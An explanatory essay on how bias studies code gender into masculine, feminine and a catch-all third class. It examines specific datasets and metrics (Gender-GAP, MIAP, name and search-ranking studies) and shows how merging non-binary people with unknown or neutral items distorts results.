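# Masculine, Feminine, Unspecified: Three-Class Gender Schemes in Bias Measurement and the Treatment of Non-Binary People

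## What a third gender class records

Researchers who study gender bias ask whether a text, dataset or computer system treats people differently according to their gender. Many use three gender labels: masculine, feminine, and a third for whatever fits neither, which studies variously call "neutral", "unknown" or "unspecified". A coding with these three labels is a three-class scheme, and its third label, under any name, is the unspecified class. Non-binary people, whose gender is not, or not only, that of a woman or a man, are often put in this class, along with much that is unrelated to them.

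The sentences "The doctor left", "The doctor left and took their bag" and "The doctor, who is non-binary, left" differ in what they convey about the doctor's gender. The first does not indicate it. The second uses a form of singular "they", which English speakers have long used for someone whose gender they do not know. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that singular "they" is now also a non-binary form. The third states the doctor's gender. A program that searches for words such as "he", "she", "father" and "Mrs" finds none and labels all three sentences unspecified. A careful human reader who can choose only masculine, feminine or unspecified may well do the same.

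### How a measurement works

In the basic procedure, a researcher chooses and labels a set of items (sentences, photographs, stories from a language model), then calculates a rate or score for each label and compares the results. If 60% of the masculine characters in a set of stories have paid jobs and 40% of the feminine ones do, the gap is 20 points.

Some papers report the counts themselves as the result. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that searches text in 55 languages for a short list of nouns for people and relatives. The sentence "my mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine counter, because "mother" is on the feminine list. The program then divides each counter by the number of words in the dataset, which gives three comparable shares.

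In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) measured gender bias in language models that fill in blanks. They wrote sentence patterns such as "[gendered word] is a [trait word] person" and took the gendered words from 94 pairs like "father" and "mother". They hid the gendered word and had the model estimate its probability. Because a model may give "father" a high probability whatever the trait, they divided this figure by the word's probability when the trait was hidden too, then took the logarithm. The bias score is the difference between the average scores for male and female words. They counted a model as unbiased if that difference was not statistically significant, or if gender explained less than 1% of the variation in scores.

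All of these results depend on how the researcher assigned the labels. A gap between "masculine" and "feminine," or between either of them and the third class, is a difference between whatever the researcher put in those classes.

### Four things a gender label may record

A "gender" label can refer to a person's gender identity, their perceived gender presentation, linguistic gender, or sex, and studies often fail to keep these separate. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 articles on gender bias in language technology and found that they consistently conflated social and linguistic gender. About half never explained what they meant by gender.

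Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which others know only if the person tells them. Perceived gender presentation is how masculine or feminine someone looks to an observer, so it depends partly on the observer. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a consensus report by an expert panel of the US National Academies, defines sex by a cluster of bodily traits that includes genitalia, gonads, chromosomes and hormones, and notes that these traits do not always all correspond to the same sex.

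Linguistic gender is a property of words, and *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) distinguishes three kinds. Grammatical gender sorts nouns by the agreement they require from other words. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", whether or not a particular mother is being discussed. Referential gender arises when a word such as "she" refers to a particular person. None of these always matches a person's gender. The German word for girl, "Mädchen", is grammatically neuter, so Muller and colleagues sort by meaning and count it as feminine. Cao and Daumé mention men who perform in drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. They also give the sentence "My cousin is a librarian", from which many listeners infer that the cousin is a woman, though no word in it indicates the cousin's gender. This is an example of gendering, which means assigning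 a gender to someone whose gender nobody has stated.

What a study can record depends on its material.

| | Text | Photograph | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | Only where the text states it | No | Yes, if the form asks and the person answers |
| Perceived gender presentation | Only through a description | Yes, as an annotator's judgement | Only if the form asks how others see the respondent |
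| Linguistic gender | Yes | No | The respondent's pronouns, if the form asks |
| Sex | Only where the text states it | No | Yes, if the form asks and the person answers |

Two sets of photograph labels acknowledge this limit. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) had annotators choose between "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". They left out a non-binary label, reasoning that nobody can tell gender identity from an image. *VisoGender* (2023), a test of how well image-and-text models match pronouns to people, likewise presents its labels as an outside annotator's perception, which may differ from the person's own identity.

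A questionnaire can record gender identity, but only if the question is well made. According to the National Academies, most forms use a single question to cover both sex and gender, and some do not specify which one respondents should report. A transgender respondent, whose gender identity differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, then has to guess which one to give.

Some gender labels do not describe a real person. For *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), researchers wrote phrases in the style of primary-school children, asked language models to guess the writer's age and gender, and coded the replies as girl, boy or non-binary. Because no child wrote the phrases, the label records only the model's guess, which cannot be right or wrong. The paper defines the label this way before reporting any results, which most papers do not do.

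### What the unspecified class can contain

Masculine and feminine labels have their own ambiguities, but each at least has a positive criterion. Items enter the unspecified class by failing to meet either one, and they can fail for unrelated reasons:

- Nothing in the item bears on gender, as in "The doctor left".
- The writer chose neutral wording, such as "parent" or "sibling", perhaps knowing the person's gender perfectly well.
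- Women and men appear equally, as in a text about one grandmother and one grandfather.
- An observer could not tell, because the person in the photograph is far away or has their back to the camera.
- A respondent withheld the answer.
- The text or the person states that the person is non-binary.

Only the last of these is a gender. Neutral wording is a writer's choice, and withholding an answer is a respondent's. An observer's failure to identify someone's gender reflects the limits of the evidence. An even balance of women and men describes a whole text, not any person in it.

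The unspecified list used by Muller and colleagues mainly holds nouns like "person" that carry no particular gender, and they acknowledge that it can be seen as aggregating masculine, feminine and non-binary genders. Because a "person" may be of any gender, a high unspecified share in their results does not show that a dataset mentions non-binary people.

A fourth label does not automatically help. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used the labels masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown. "Unknown" covered cases where a gender might apply but a reader could not infer it. "Neutral" covered characters with a non-binary identity and also beings that have no gender by definition, such as a magic tree. These definitions separate the doctor who simply left, who is unknown, from the non-binary doctor, who is neutral, but they put the non-binary doctor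 in the same class as beings without a gender. In the paper's Wikipedia data, the adjectives most typical of neutral pages included "volcanic", "glacial" and "tropical", which suggests that the label mostly applied to articles about places. Dinan and colleagues explained that other gender identities needed more nuanced study than untrained online workers could provide.

Researchers can also be wrong about what their own third class contains. Devinney and colleagues report that in an earlier project on news texts, they set up a category for people who had a gender but were neither men nor women. The texts contained almost no non-binary people, and the category filled up with mixed-gender groups instead. They noticed this when they checked the category's contents against their definition, and they then collected different texts that did mention non-binary people. If they had looked only at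 the totals, they would have reported findings about mixed-gender groups as findings about non-binary people.

The leftover group can also be very large. In *BOLD* (2021), a set of prompts for testing bias in machine-written text, the automatic measures classed only 6.57% of texts about professions as male or female.

### Merging at coding and merging at analysis

Merging means putting two or more distinguishable categories under one label, and a great deal depends on when it happens.

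Merging at coding happens when the annotator or program records the label. If the non-binary doctor and the tree are both labeled "neutral" in the data file, no later calculation can distinguish them from the labels alone. Someone would have to relabel the original sentences, if they still exist.

Merging at analysis happens after the answers are recorded. The file still lists "non-binary" and "no answer" separately, and the researcher combines them for a table or a statistical test. Anyone with the file can undo this in minutes. Survey offices often merge small groups this way. The National Academies describe how American Indians and Alaska Natives are put into "other" categories because samples are small, and see a similar problem in data on sexual and gender minorities.

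The distinction is slightly less clear in practice, because whether a merger can be reversed depends on who holds the detailed file. Schumann and colleagues had gender presentation labels for people who looked young and used them in their own analysis, but set them all to "unknown" in the released dataset to guard against misuse. They can still reverse this merger, but people who download the data cannot, just as no one can reverse a merger made at coding.

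### What merging does to a result

Suppose an unspecified class contains two kinds of item, people stated to be non-binary and people whose gender nobody stated. Let w be the non-binary share of the class. The rate for the whole class is then a weighted average:

merged rate = w × (non-binary rate) + (1 − w) × (unstated rate)

Suppose a researcher measures how often a system attaches a negative description to a person. The third class has 1,000 items. Fifty refer to non-binary people, and 70% of these get a negative description. The other 950 refer to people of unstated gender, and 50% of these do. The non-binary share, w, is 0.05, so the merged rate is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 50% = 51%. The system gives non-binary people negative descriptions 20 points more often than people of unstated gender, but the published rate is only one point above the rate for the unstated group. In general, this visible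 difference is the true gap multiplied by w, so it shrinks as non-binary people make up less of the class.

A reader who knows that w is 5% still cannot recover the non-binary rate from the merged figure of 51% alone. It could be anywhere from 0%, if the unstated rate were about 53.7%, to 100%, if the unstated rate were about 48.4%. The merged rate can also change when nobody's treatment has. If the non-binary and unstated rates stay at 70% and 50%, raising the non-binary share of the class from 5% to 30% raises the merged rate from 51% to 56%. Two studies with different mixtures could therefore report rates several points apart for a system that behaved identically in both.

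The merger does not affect the comparison between the masculine and feminine classes. Researchers who only want to know whether a system treats women and men differently can therefore use the merged class, as long as they do not present its figure as a finding about non-binary people.

Keeping the groups apart also makes each group's rate less precise, because it is based on fewer items. By the usual approximation, a rate of 70% from 50 items has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it can still be distinguished from 50%. With ten items the margin is about 28 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

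How far the two rates differ has to be measured, and one result suggests that nobody should assume they are close. Shrestha and colleagues ran their test separately for neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" that some non-binary people use. The model ALBERT showed no bias between male and female words but the most bias of any tested model on neopronouns. RoBERTa-large showed the reverse, with the most bias between male and female words and little or none on neopronouns.

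### How common two-gender coding still is

A third gender class has its faults, but many studies don't have one at all. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) surveyed 106 articles on bias in languages other than English, published up to the end of 2024. In 72 of them (67.92%), the words used to represent gender covered only male and female. Eighteen (16.98%) included non-binary people, and eight (7.55%) included transgender people. These percentages are shares of all 106 articles, but only 92 dealt with gender bias, and the 72 articles limited to male and female are about 78% of those.

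Other counts are higher. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed ten years of papers from four leading venues and found 151 that studied gender bias, of which 138 treated gender as strictly binary. The samples behind these counts differ too much to show a trend, but two-gender coding is not rare in any of them. It is also rarely an oversight, since 114 of those 138 papers named it as a limitation, often explaining that the available datasets had only two labels. A recent example of this data constraint is *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), which compares a language model's assumptions about occupations with US employment statistics. Those statistics count only women and men, so they would have provided no comparison for a third label in the model's output.

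Under a two-gender scheme, the coder has to guess a gender for each of the three doctors or drop the item. Strauss, Borges and colleagues (2020), in *Nonbinary Systems*, describe both outcomes in studies of the planetary science workforce that inferred gender from first names, and call the effect on non-binary colleagues erasure. An unspecified class at least keeps the item in the data.

A scheme with a third label does not necessarily recognise a third gender. In the first batch of 126 articles that Devinney and colleagues read, 118 considered only men and women, and seven had a category for neutrality, meaning mixed groups or unknowns. An article could have both tags. Of the eight articles outside the binary group, seven had no discernible model of gender, so at least six of the seven articles with a neutral category must also have counted as binary.

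## Counting gendered words and documents in text

The Gender-GAP Pipeline, a word-counting program that Muller and colleagues released in 2023, came out of machine translation research at Meta. A translation system trained mostly on sentences about men may do worse on sentences about women. The team wanted anyone who publishes a translation dataset to report how often each gender appears in it, using one method that would work in 55 languages. They say they limited the scheme to three classes because it had to cover so many languages.

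### Building the word list

The classes are masculine, feminine and unspecified. Each has a list of about ten common English nouns for people and relatives, in singular and plural, taken from an earlier English dataset called HolisticBias. Even languages without grammatical gender, such as Finnish and Turkish, usually mark gender in some nouns of this kind, so a short list of them can work in more languages than a list of pronouns.

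Native speakers with excellent English then translated the list. They could give several translations for one English noun, and they added forms for case and level of formality where their language has them. Estonian ended up with about seven times as many forms as the average language because its nouns change form by case, as in "naine" ("woman") and "naisele" ("to a woman").

Translation could change how a word was classified. Spanish "abuelos" can mean either grandfathers or grandparents, so it went into both the masculine and the unspecified lists. Some languages have no neutral equivalent for some English words. Lithuanian speakers can translate "siblings" only as "broliai ir seserys" (brothers and sisters), so a mention that adds one to the unspecified count in English adds one masculine and one feminine word in Lithuanian.

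The unspecified class in this scheme has its own word list, and words on none of the three lists are not counted. "The doctor left" adds nothing to any class because "doctor" is not listed. In the two translation datasets that the team examined, roughly nine in ten sentences contained no listed noun.

Muller and colleagues knew of more detailed gender word lists, but those were mostly for English and did not always translate easily. In their limitations section, they write that three classes restrict the method to binary genders, and that they "only measure imperfectly" non-binary genders through the unspecified class. Even this seems to overstate what the method measures, because the program matches nouns and "non-binary" is an adjective. The phrases "a non-binary person" and "a tall person" therefore each add one to the unspecified count.

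### One sentence in English and Spanish

Suppose a dataset consists of a single sentence, "My grandparents know a non-binary person". The program splits it into words and looks each one up. "Grandparents" and "person" are on the unspecified list, and the other four words are on no list. The unspecified share is therefore two out of six words, or 33%, and the masculine and feminine shares are zero.

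In Spanish the sentence could be "Mis abuelos conocen a una persona no binaria", which has eight words. "Abuelos" is on both the masculine and unspecified lists, so it adds one to each count. "Persona" adds one more to unspecified. The shares are now 12.5% masculine and 25% unspecified, although the translation adds no information about anyone. The masculine share comes from the Spanish convention of using the masculine plural for mixed groups.

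Classifying "persona" also requires a choice between meaning and grammar, because the Spanish noun is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, which is why the sentence has "una" and "binaria". Muller and colleagues sort nouns by meaning, as with the German "Mädchen", and by that rule "persona" belongs in the unspecified class, like "person". A method that sorted by grammar would count it as feminine.

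Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) developed a method of that kind in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*. They had the language model GPT-4 Turbo find every noun and pronoun in a Spanish sentence, decide whether it referred to a person, and label its grammatical gender as either masculine or feminine. For the sentence about the grandparents, the method would count "abuelos" as masculine and "persona" as feminine. The result would be a one-to-one balance of men and women, even though the only gender stated in the sentence is non-binary.

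Words like "persona", which keep one grammatical gender for everybody, are common enough to change the results. Derner and colleagues report that these made up 5.8% of the words for people in their data, and that the method counted 73.7% of them as feminine. Across all their samples, it found 4,964 masculine and 1,078 feminine words, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Based on those percentages, about 260 of the feminine words, or nearly a quarter, fit a person of any gender. Leaving out all words of this type would raise the ratio to about 5.9 to 1. A scheme with a third class could have put them in that class.

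### What the counts showed in 2023

Muller and colleagues ran their program on three datasets. FLORES contains sentences from Wikipedia-based text that translators put from English into 200 languages. NTREX contains news stories, also translated from English. Common Crawl is a large collection of web pages. On average across languages, masculine nouns outnumbered feminine ones in all three:

| Average share of all words | Feminine | Masculine | Unspecified |
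|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.128% | 0.144% | 0.302% |
| NTREX | 0.180% | 0.224% | 0.329% |
| Common Crawl | 0.212% | 0.260% | 0.251% |

The direction of the gender lean varied with the kind of text. Lithuanian leaned masculine in the news stories and feminine on the web. English leaned feminine in FLORES (0.121% feminine, 0.065% masculine) and masculine in NTREX.

These percentages are small, and some are based on few words. The team called a language skewed if the gap between its masculine and feminine shares was more than twice the standard error, a measure of how much a figure would vary by chance. By this rule they found 30 of 45 languages skewed toward the masculine in NTREX. But the paper gives the gaps as percentages, while its standard errors match the word counts only if read as proportions, so they look a hundred times too small next to the gaps. Arabic, which the paper lists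 as skewed, had about 54 feminine words (0.105%) and 55 masculine ones (0.107%) out of 51,388. With the units matched, Arabic and English would both count as balanced in NTREX, while Spanish, Italian and Belarusian would still lean clearly masculine.

FLORES allows a more interesting comparison, because the sentences in every language are translations of the same English originals. Multiplying the published shares by the number of words in each translation gives these approximate counts:

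| Language | Feminine | Masculine | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 28 | 15 | 88 |
| Spanish | 28 | 54 | 70 |
| Lithuanian | 27 | 17 | 24 |
| Korean | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Vietnamese | 35 | 76 | 364 |

Muller and colleagues warn against ranking languages by these numbers, since the word lists are not fully parallel and languages divide text into words differently. The numbers are still informative about the method, because all five rows describe the same people, so the differences must come from the languages, the translators or the lists. The unspecified counts of 2 in Korean and 364 in Vietnamese cannot measure how often the texts leave someone's gender open.

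Examples from the paper show some of the causes. An English headline about a shark that injured a "13-year-old" contains no listed noun, but the Spanish translator wrote "niño" (boy), which adds one masculine word. Muller and colleagues treat this as a bias in the translation because another wording could have left the gender open, although the translator may have known from the rest of the story that the child was a boy. In Catalan, "younger shoppers" became "consumidors més joves", and the program counted the adjective "joves" as an unspecified noun. In Vietnamese, "ba" means both "father" and "three", so a sentence about a pharmacy sale three years earlier added one to the masculine count. The paper does not explain the huge unspecified count in Vietnamese, but a similar accident with a very common word would produce it. In Korean, the program counts too few nouns, probably because the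 language attaches particles directly to nouns and the program then fails to recognise them.

The Spanish row matters most for the third class. Its feminine count is the same as in English, but its masculine count is more than three times as high. A merged third class normally doesn't affect the comparison between masculine and feminine, but that depends on each word having only one label. When "abuelos" counts as both unspecified and masculine, every mention of grandparents increases men's apparent lead over women.

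### Later multilingual work

Since 2023, researchers have mostly moved from fixed lists to methods that use the whole sentence. Derner and colleagues tested their method on 100 hand-labelled sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled 89.4% of the words correctly. They then took samples of 1,000 English-Spanish sentence pairs from four collections. The Spanish text had 3.9 to 6 masculine words for each feminine one. For the English text, they counted words from an 18-word list of pronouns and nouns such as "he" and "woman", and the ratio was about 1.1 to 3.4.

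They advise caution in comparing the English and Spanish counts because the methods differ. In a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs from European Parliament speeches, the English list matched 55 words, while the Spanish method found 677 words for people. The English list does not include words like "doctor" or "minister", but the Spanish method counts their equivalents because they have a grammatical gender. Many words that a three-class scheme would call unspecified in English are therefore counted as masculine or feminine in Spanish without any judgement about the person.

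Derner and colleagues deliberately count mixed groups as masculine. They note that "doctores" can refer to women and men together but that many guidelines now prefer "doctoras y doctores", and they argue that the masculine plural itself makes women less visible. Their choice is reasonable for measuring wording, but it makes the ratio a poor estimate of how many men and women a text mentions. The ratio also excludes non-binary people, which the paper lists as a limitation and attributes to the structure of Spanish.

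Human annotators can separate these cases, which a word list cannot do. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a test of gender-neutral translation, had people mark each word in the translated sentences that would need to change in a neutral version. They found more than 600 different gendered words per language, compared with the roughly 30 English nouns that Gender-GAP started from. Italian and Greek had the most, since they mark gender on some verb forms as well as on nouns and adjectives. In the sentences that called for neutral wording, most of the marked words were masculine forms used for a mixed group or for someone of unknown gender. The annotation therefore records both that the form is masculine and that the people may not all be men, a distinction that is lost when a word like "abuelos" is only counted.

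Some other languages do not mark the distinction that a test depends on. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of Finnish, where the pronoun "hän" means both "he" and "she". "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become "Hän oli arka", so a test cannot compare a model's responses to the two sentences. A pronoun count in Finnish would put everyone in the unspecified class. In strongly gendered languages, changing one person's gender can change the endings of several other words, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the model's output.

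*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises multilingual tests for still treating grammatical gender and gender in meaning as the same, including EuroGEST, a test of gender stereotypes in 30 European languages. The paper proposes a way to separate the two inside a model's numerical representations of words, but it studies nouns for objects and so offers no new gender class for people.

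### Where a non-binary engineer goes

A phrase such as "a non-binary engineer" is a simple test of any scheme's rules because it states a gender but uses a neutral noun. Three text schemes besides Gender-GAP have a class called "neutral", and they give quite different answers. Dinan and colleagues trained a program to label text by gender. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, labelled passages that search engines return. You, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender Labels*, labelled first names.

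| Scheme | Class for "a non-binary engineer" | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Muller and colleagues | None | An inference: "engineer" is on no list |
| Dinan and colleagues | Neutral | The written definition |
| Mousavian and colleagues | Probably neutral | An inference from a catch-all rule |
| You and colleagues | Depends on first name and birth year | An inference: the rule uses nothing else |

#### Biographies and dialogue

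Only Dinan and colleagues wrote a rule for this case, a definition of "neutral" that mentions non-binary characters. They did not apply it by hand to most of their data, so its effect in practice is less certain. They labelled Wikipedia biographies by counting "he", "she" and "they". An article about a non-binary engineer who goes by "they" would probably be labelled neutral, and one about a non-binary engineer who goes by "she" would probably be labelled feminine. An article that often uses "they" for a group of colleagues could also be labelled neutral.

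The scheme also distinguishes the person a text is about, the person it addresses, and the person speaking. "I'm a non-binary engineer" concerns the speaker. The definition of neutral applies to speakers and addressees too, but their training data contained only masculine, feminine and unknown labels, and the model could not output "unknown". When the gender of a speaker or addressee was missing, the team assigned masculine or feminine at random and switched the label between passes through the data, so that the model would learn to favour neither. This let them keep the examples, but it gave the model almost no training signal for labelling a speaker neutral.

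The model did learn the neutral class for the people a text is about, though not well. On Wikipedia it recognised 87.4% of masculine texts, 86.7% of feminine ones and 55.2% of neutral ones. Dinan and colleagues then built a cleaner test set, called MDGender, in which online workers rewrote sentences to make clear they were about a man or a woman. It has no neutral items, so the more reliable of their two evaluations does not measure how the model handles text about non-binary people. Among the workers, 0.21% described themselves as non-binary and about 14% preferred not to give their gender.

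The team again excluded the third class, neutral, when it applied the model. To test whether offensive comments were more often masculine than inoffensive ones, it calculated percentages only from comments the model had labelled masculine or feminine. Among comments classified by speaker, 65% of the offensive ones were masculine, compared with 42% of the inoffensive ones.

#### Search results

Mousavian and colleagues studied whether search engines favour passages about one gender. They had 180 online workers label 893 passages as male, female or neutral. Three workers labelled each passage, and the majority decided its label. Under the guidelines, a passage is neutral if it does not refer to a specific gender or if it discusses "both genders (male and female) equally". A passage about the durability of jewellery is neutral for the first reason, and one that gives equal space to brides and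 grooms is neutral for the second. A list of five male computer scientists and Grace Hopper counts as male.

The guidelines do not mention cases like the non-binary engineer, and their written rules do not fit them. A passage about a non-binary engineer refers to a specific gender, so it fails the first definition of neutral, and it does not discuss men and women equally, so it fails the second. One instruction tells workers to choose male or female if a passage is explicitly about "a person with a specific gender", but each of those labels requires terms for that gender. The guidelines end by classing any other document as neutral, so most workers would presumably choose neutral for lack of anything better.

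The result was 636 neutral passages, 144 male and 113 female. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right for 71% of the passages. The best language model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was right for 82%, only 11 percentage points more.

The neutral class then affects the fairness score directly. Each position in a ranking has a weight, 1/log₂(1 + rank), so the top result counts most. A class's exposure is the total weight of its passages divided by the total weight of all of them. The score is:

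fairness = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the researcher values neutral results. Suppose a search for engineers returns a passage about a non-binary engineer, then one about a man, then one about a woman. Their weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, so the neutral exposure is 0.47, the male 0.30 and the female 0.23. With α at 0.5, the score is about 0.20. If the search engine replaces the first passage with one about bridges that mentions nobody, the score does not change. If it returns only such passages, the score rises to 0.5, the highest possible value for that α.

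This may suit a researcher who thinks that a search for engineers should return pages without gendered wording, but it cannot detect a search engine that ranks pages about non-binary people low. Mousavian and colleagues suggest an extension to more than two genders, which would replace the gap between male and female with the gap between the most and least exposed groups. The formula would be easy to change, but relabelling would be harder because someone would have to go back through the 636 neutral passages to find any that concern non-binary people.

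The study does improve on simple word counts in one respect. An older measure classed a passage about a nine-year-old boy as neutral because its male and female words seemed to balance, as in "his mother" and "her sons". A language model correctly labelled the passage male. Classifying by meaning can thus remove some misclassified items from the neutral class, even when the class remains mixed.

#### Names

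"Neutral" has yet another meaning in a study by You and colleagues, who tested whether language models can guess the gender associated with a first name. They used birth records from the United States, France and the Canadian province of Alberta. A name is neutral in a given year if at least 10% of the children given it were registered as girls and at least 10% as boys. It is female or male if at least 85% were registered as that sex. A name that went to girls 88% of the time therefore meets both the neutral and the female criteria.

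The class describes the name rather than the person, and it can change over time. "Victory" was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. The records contain only two sexes, so every child with a neutral name was registered as a girl or a boy. A non-binary person called Victory would be labelled male if born in 1933 and neutral if born in 2016, the same as anyone else with that name and birth year.

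You et al. say that a name does not reveal anyone's true gender identity. Yet they call their three labels "non-binary gender labels" and present the neutral class as a step toward including people outside the binary. The data do not support that description. The neutral class does let a program avoid guessing "male" or "female" when a name gives weak evidence, which may spare some people a wrong label, whatever their gender.

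Their main finding was that most models recognised over 80% of male and female names but under 40% of neutral ones. On American names, GPT-3.5 identified 92% of the male names, 97% of the female ones and 16% of the neutral ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the prompt. The researchers told the models to answer "neutral" if a name was not predominantly associated with any single gender, but they themselves classed a name with 75% boys and 25% girls as neutral. A model that called such a name male would have been marked wrong despite following the prompt reasonably well.

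Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern. It called nearly every name neutral, so it got 99.7% of neutral names right but only 2% of male names and 6% of female names. You et al. suggest that its training had rewarded inclusive answers. If so, its "neutral" answers may often have been non-answers, whereas "neutral" in the answer key described a pattern in birth records.

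## Labelling people in photographs

A text may state someone's gender, or at least contain a pronoun, but an observer labelling a photograph can record only perceived gender presentation. Who is put in the third class depends on how observers treat people they cannot classify as masculine or feminine, and on which answers the researchers allow.

In 2021, Schumann and colleagues at Google released a set of labels called MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People). Other researchers later reported results for its third class as if it were a group of people like the other two.

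### How annotators labelled people in MIAP

MIAP covers 100,000 photographs from Open Images, a collection of about nine million. Open Images already had five labels for people: person, man, woman, boy and girl. A program proposed labels for each photograph, and human annotators confirmed or rejected them. Annotators then drew boxes around whatever matched the most specific confirmed labels. If "person" and "woman" both applied to a photograph, they boxed only the women. Schumann and colleagues show one picture in which this left several men in suits without a box.

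They also describe an imaginary photograph of a man, a woman, a boy, a girl and someone whose gender presentation is unidentifiable or nonconforming. Annotators would look for a match to each of the four specific labels and might never draw a box around the fifth person, who would then be missing from the data.

For MIAP, annotators first drew a box around every person, then labelled gender presentation and age. This added boxes to 30,474 of the photographs and raised the total number of boxes from 357,870 to 454,331. Of the three gender labels, "unknown" had the strongest statistical association with photographs where boxes had been missing. The old procedure had mostly missed people who were hard to classify, and the third class restored many of them to the dataset.

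The guidelines told annotators to consider a person's whole appearance, since someone can wear jewellery and still present as predominantly masculine, or have short hair and still present as predominantly feminine. Annotators could choose either label even when the face was hidden. "Unknown" was for pictures with too little information to decide.

The annotators were paid workers in India, according to the dataset's documentation, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) reprint in *Data Cards*. Open Images contains a disproportionate number of photographs from North America and Europe. The labels therefore record how observers in one country read the hair and clothes of people who mostly lived elsewhere. The annotation guidelines include a warning that norms of gender expression vary between cultures.

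### Why MIAP has no non-binary label

Schumann and colleagues left out "non-binary" on the grounds that an image cannot reveal gender identity, which they argue researchers should use only where participants can report it themselves. This reasoning applies equally to women and men, and MIAP therefore replaces "female" and "male" with labels that describe appearance. But it does not rule out a third appearance label, such as "androgynous". Without one, an annotator who sees someone clearly and finds them equally masculine and feminine must choose either masculine or feminine, or mark them "unknown" even though the picture does not lack information.

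A reasonable argument against adding such a label is that readers would probably take "androgynous" to mean "non-binary", and the two don't match. Many non-binary people look conventionally feminine or masculine, and many androgynous-looking people are women or men. The same fact limits the use of MIAP's existing classes, because non-binary people must be spread across all three and no label shows where they are. "Unknown" is therefore not a stand-in for "non-binary", though whether this argument also answers the charge of erasure is a wider question.

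### What "unknown" contains

"Unknown" is the largest of the three classes:

| Perceived gender presentation | Boxes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predominantly feminine | 100,672 | 22.2% |
| Predominantly masculine | 174,047 | 38.3% |
| Unknown | 179,612 | 39.5% |

Even these figures are too low for the version Google released, because they date from before the team relabelled everyone marked "young" as "unknown". If all 28,806 boxes marked "young" had previously been feminine or masculine, the change would have raised the unknown share to 45.9%. Some were presumably unknown already, so the released figure should lie somewhere between 39.5% and 45.9%. The documentation gives 39.5% but also states that "young" people are always unknown, so its percentage seems to describe the earlier labels.

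Many of the other boxes are small. Of the boxes where both gender and age are unknown, 48.5% cover less than 1% of the picture, compared with 17.2% of those where annotators could label both. In a photograph of 1,000 by 800 pixels, 1% is a rectangle of 80 by 100 pixels. The box must contain the person's whole visible body, so the face may be a few pixels across. The documentation attributes these cases to people who are far away or partly hidden.

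The dataset's creators added this section on box sizes only after reviewers inside Google questioned the data, according to Pushkarna and colleagues. The reviewers saw that nearly 40% of the age labels were unknown and could not tell whether that was acceptable, which led to a discussion of what "unknown" meant. Without the section, readers would have had no indication of why the third class was so large.

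Annotators drew a single box around a group of five or more people standing together, and they also boxed paintings and figurines. A box around a mixed crowd still gets only one gender label, and "unknown" is probably the best available. MIAP flags groups and depictions in separate fields, so a researcher can remove them. But it has no field that distinguishes a clearly visible androgynous adult from someone the annotator could barely see.

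### An error rate for people of "unknown" gender

*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) used MIAP and three other datasets to test face detection services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Face detection means locating faces in a picture without identifying anyone. The study tested whether damage to a picture affects detection more for some groups than for others.

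They made 75 damaged copies of each picture, applying 15 types of damage at five levels of severity. The types included blur, random noise, snow and pixelation. They then ran the original and the copies through each service and compared the number of faces it found:

error = 1 if the two numbers differ, and 0 if they are the same

The error rate for a group is the average of these ones and zeros. If a service finds two faces in the original and one in a blurred copy, that is an error. If it misses a person in both, the counts match and no error is recorded. The measure therefore tests whether a service's answer for a damaged picture is consistent with its own answer for the clean one. The team used it because the datasets did not mark the true positions of faces. As a check, the team marked the faces by hand in 772 pictures and found that errors in the face count closely tracked a standard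 measure of precision (a correlation of 0.91).

For the MIAP pictures, they reported these rates:

| Label | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predominantly feminine | 13.7% |
| Predominantly masculine | 15.4% |
| Unknown | 19.3% |
| Unknown, without people marked "young" | 19.9% |

Dooley (2022) repeated the figures in a thesis proposal, *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, so they appear under both dates.

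The last two rows cover faces that annotators labelled "unknown" because the picture lacked information. They are therefore not a result about non-binary people, although the paper introduces them with the phrase "Stepping outside the gender binary", which suggests that they are. Such pictures are likely to be difficult for a face detector too. Dooley and colleagues suggest that the faces in this class may be small or hidden, and call for more work on the causes.

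Other results in the same paper show that the conditions of a photograph can produce gaps of this size. The error rate for women was 8.9% in a dataset of videos that actors had recorded of themselves for research, and 18.8% in a dataset of faces cropped from everyday photographs. In the actors' videos, dim light alone raised the error rate by 4.7 points, from 7.8% to 12.5%. By comparison, MIAP's unknown class is 3.9 points above the masculine class and 5.6 above the feminine one.

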